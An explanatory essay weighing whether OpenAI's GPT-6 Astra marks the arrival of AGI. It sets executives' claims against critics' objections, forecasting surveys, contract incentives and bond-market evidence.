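Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. He also expects that in a couple of years people will date AGI's arrival to around the time of the briefing, perhaps to Astra itself. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes this as a historical claim rather than a measurement,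 which makes it hard to refute.

Brockman's main argument is that Astra can operate a computer. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him saying that it fills out forms and works through spreadsheets and web pages, often faster than any person. Until now, he says, developers had to write a separate connector for each program an agent used. A model that can use any program through the screen can attempt most office work, but it may not do that work well. Astra passed only 20.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents a desktop computer.

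OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch left out one of the company's own tests of such work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Artificial Analysis's version of that test, which covers 44 occupations. Brockman seems to use a looser standard. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that earlier in 2026, when he put himself at "70 to 80% there", he told an interviewer that AGI would still be jagged but would handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

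On 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that "AGI has arrived", without saying what he meant. His earlier and later remarks suggest two different meanings. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was here, after Fridman defined it as a system that could start and run a technology company worth over $1 billion. Jacobs (2026) reports in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that Huang was thinking of a briefly popular app, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

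At a conference in mid-September, Jensen Huang again said we had reached AGI. According to 龙 (2026), in the Chinese news report *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠”*, he explained that he needs a self-driving car only to drive, not to make him an omelette, and that it is already superintelligent within that narrow field. That may be true, but a car that can only drive does not have general intelligence.

Altman was less enthusiastic about the term AGI. Shortly before the launch, he called it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast, according to Information Age. A year earlier, he had called it "not a super-useful term" (Fortune, 2025). Still, he linked AGI to a specific ability that others can look for when he told guests at a preview of Astra that he expected it to be the first model to invent new things that matter, which he described as "a very AGI-like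 thing" (Axios, 2026).

Some people who don't sell AI also think AGI is here. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Gubrud, the physicist who coined the term, said so in early 2026, although his own 1997 definition is demanding. The novelist Robin Sloan wrote in January that "generality has been achieved" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He argues that developers built every earlier landmark system, such as AlphaGo, for one purpose, while language models turned out to be useful for almost anything. His claim is about breadth and doesn't require models to match people at any particular task.

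### Money and the word AGI

Huang has a commercial interest in the subject, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) points out that his post also promised 400,000 more GPUs, and that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution on the same day. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day, while shares in CoreWeave, whose business depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%.

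OpenAI used to have a contractual interest in how AGI was defined. When it first sought money from Microsoft, it offered to license its "pre-AGI technologies", and Willison observes that such a contract needs a more concrete test than the Charter's definition. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed to define AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit. This would have been a strange test of intelligence, because profit depends on how well a system sells as well as on how capable it is.

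While the clause was in force, a finding of AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, so OpenAI stood to gain from one and Microsoft stood to lose. Tech Trenches reports that on 27 April 2026 the companies changed the deal so that payments continue through 2030 regardless of technical progress. Brockman welcomed the AGI era 129 days later, at a briefing where he also said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

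The new deal removes OpenAI's most direct financial reason to declare AGI, which makes Brockman's claim a little more credible. But it also removes the independent panel that would have had to verify a declaration, and the company still benefits if customers and future shareholders believe him.

The figures OpenAI published with Astra should also be read with caution. Live Science reports that after the launch the company lowered the model's stated hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) from 4.2% to 2.0%, then changed it back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed the shifting numbers to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with small changes until the score is as high as possible.

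The critics have commercial interests too. Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, now runs a company developing an alternative to language models, and Hassabis runs one of OpenAI's main rivals.

### Abilities the critics say are missing

Marcus responded on the day of the launch with *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He accepts that Astra is probably a genuine advance, and he feels vindicated because he has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world. Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games look a lot like such models. He thinks nobody has shown that this skill is robust enough to work outside the games, and he expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world.

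Marcus would like to see Astra try ten tasks on which he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them. The three that Roytburg lists are mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The objection is fair for the screenplay, which hardly any educated adult could write, but not for the video game. Marcus also chose the tasks well before Astra existed, so he didn't raise the standard in response to it.

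Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age on 7 September that he would "eat [his] hat" if Astra didn't fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, given the mistakes agents make in shops and cafés, but he didn't name a task. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy made a similar complaint in July 2024, quoted by R&D World, that the best models of the time could solve complex mathematics but still struggled with "some very dumb problems".

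In October 2025 Karpathy told Dwarkesh that AGI was about a decade away, partly because agents couldn't use computers well or keep learning from experience. Brockman claims that Astra can now use computers well. Continual learning is still mostly a research project.

In comments from before Astra that Bauschard cites, Hassabis says AGI needs the full range of human cognitive abilities without large gaps between them. He has also proposed a much harder test, in which a model trained only on what people knew in 1910 would have to come up with general relativity. Success would be very strong evidence of invention, but failure would be hard to interpret. The model might fail for lack of data, since far less text survives from before 1910 than frontier models train on, and nearly every physicist alive in 1910 would have failed too.

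In September 2026 the French publication Alliancy quoted LeCun calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that they lack the understanding of the physical world needed to predict the effects of their actions and plan accordingly. Astra did predict and plan in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but those take place on a small grid where the same move always has the same effect.

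Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejects the claim for a different reason. She told Information Age that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. If she is right, nobody can confidently rule out that Astra is AGI either.

### Who changed his mind

Marcus conceded that Astra was progress of a kind he had wanted, but he did not concede that it was AGI. Hassabis's and Karpathy's comments predate Astra, so they are weak evidence of what either man thinks of it.

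Chollet has changed his estimate of the speed of progress. Semafor reports that when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, he said a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. He reportedly expected a frontier model to need about a year to reach the top of the test, and said after Astra's launch that it had taken about half that time. His reaction is more informative than most because he had said in advance what would impress him and when he expected it.

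Readers could easily get the opposite impression of Chollet's views. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (October 2026), Afifi-Sabet reprinted his 2024 remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet added that no language model had come close to succeeding at ARC-AGI, although Astra had scored 99.9% a month earlier. Voss (2026) repeated the remark in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, whose headline refers to a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo made in January and has since updated.

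### Surveys about the date of AGI

Surveys collect more opinions than news reports do, and most respondents have less at stake than Brockman or Huang. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a regular panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts.

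| Survey and date of answers | Respondents | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | AI researchers | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April to May 2026 | Experts | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
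| Forecasting Research Institute, April to May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

The wording of the question greatly changes the forecast date. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The two AI Impacts dates should therefore be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The researchers surveyed evidently pictured something different when they thought about whole occupations, which makes it hard to take either date very seriously.

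Metaculus forecasts show a smaller effect of the same kind. The question with the later date also requires a machine to assemble a model car from instructions, which adds about four years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's standard for AGI is so high that a model that outperformed nearly every lawyer, accountant and programmer would still fail if it was only an average therapist. The experts' median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, which they give an 80% chance. They therefore give AGI of this kind half of that, a 40% chance, of arriving by 2050. Someone could agree with them and still believe that Astra already matches a typical adult at most cognitive tasks.

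These forecasts are also out of date. AI Impacts collected responses to a newer survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, 21 months later. None of the respondents had seen the models that later did well at ARC-AGI-3. Even the forecasts from spring and summer 2026 came before Astra.

Experts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert does so substantially. This is a good reason to think AGI may come before 2050, but it doesn't show how much earlier. Models have improved faster on benchmarks than in most paid work, and the Institute's definition of AGI depends on paid work.

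Sceptics often cite an older survey. Voss reports that in March 2025, 76% of 475 researchers told the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They were judging only the approaches of that time, and developers have changed their methods since. If Astra did turn out to be AGI, these researchers could still say that it took more than scale.

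Most surveys ask when AGI will arrive, not whether it already has. A respondent who gives a distant date implies that it hasn't, but only under that survey's definition. The Forecasting Research Institute comes closest to asking whether AGI has arrived, because its forecast is about when most of the panel will agree that it exists. Asking the panel directly, under both the current definition and an easier one, would show how many experts disagree with Brockman about Astra and how many disagree only about what "AGI" means.

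### What investors seem to expect

Bond prices offer another kind of forecast, from people who lose money if they are wrong. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that interest rates are a better guide than share prices, which depend on too many other things. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and this pushes up interest rates. In a standard economic model,

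$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

where $r$ is the interest rate after inflation, $\rho$ is how impatient people are, $g$ is the growth they expect, and $\theta$ is how much they want to spread their spending evenly over time. Halperin's rule of thumb is that one extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to the interest rate, which corresponds to $\theta = 1$. If investors expected AI to produce growth of 10% a year, rates after inflation should be close to 10%.

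Interest rates are nowhere near that level. They have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, but from an unusually low level, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term yields on US government bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. Halperin thinks this suggests that investors were disappointed. Yields might instead have fallen because investors worried that AI would take their jobs, since people who fear for their income save more, which lowers interest rates.

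In a survey Halperin helped run, most groups, from the general public to AI researchers, similarly expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. This is good evidence that few people expect explosive growth soon, but much weaker evidence about whether a model already matches people at cognitive tasks, since adoption can lag behind ability.
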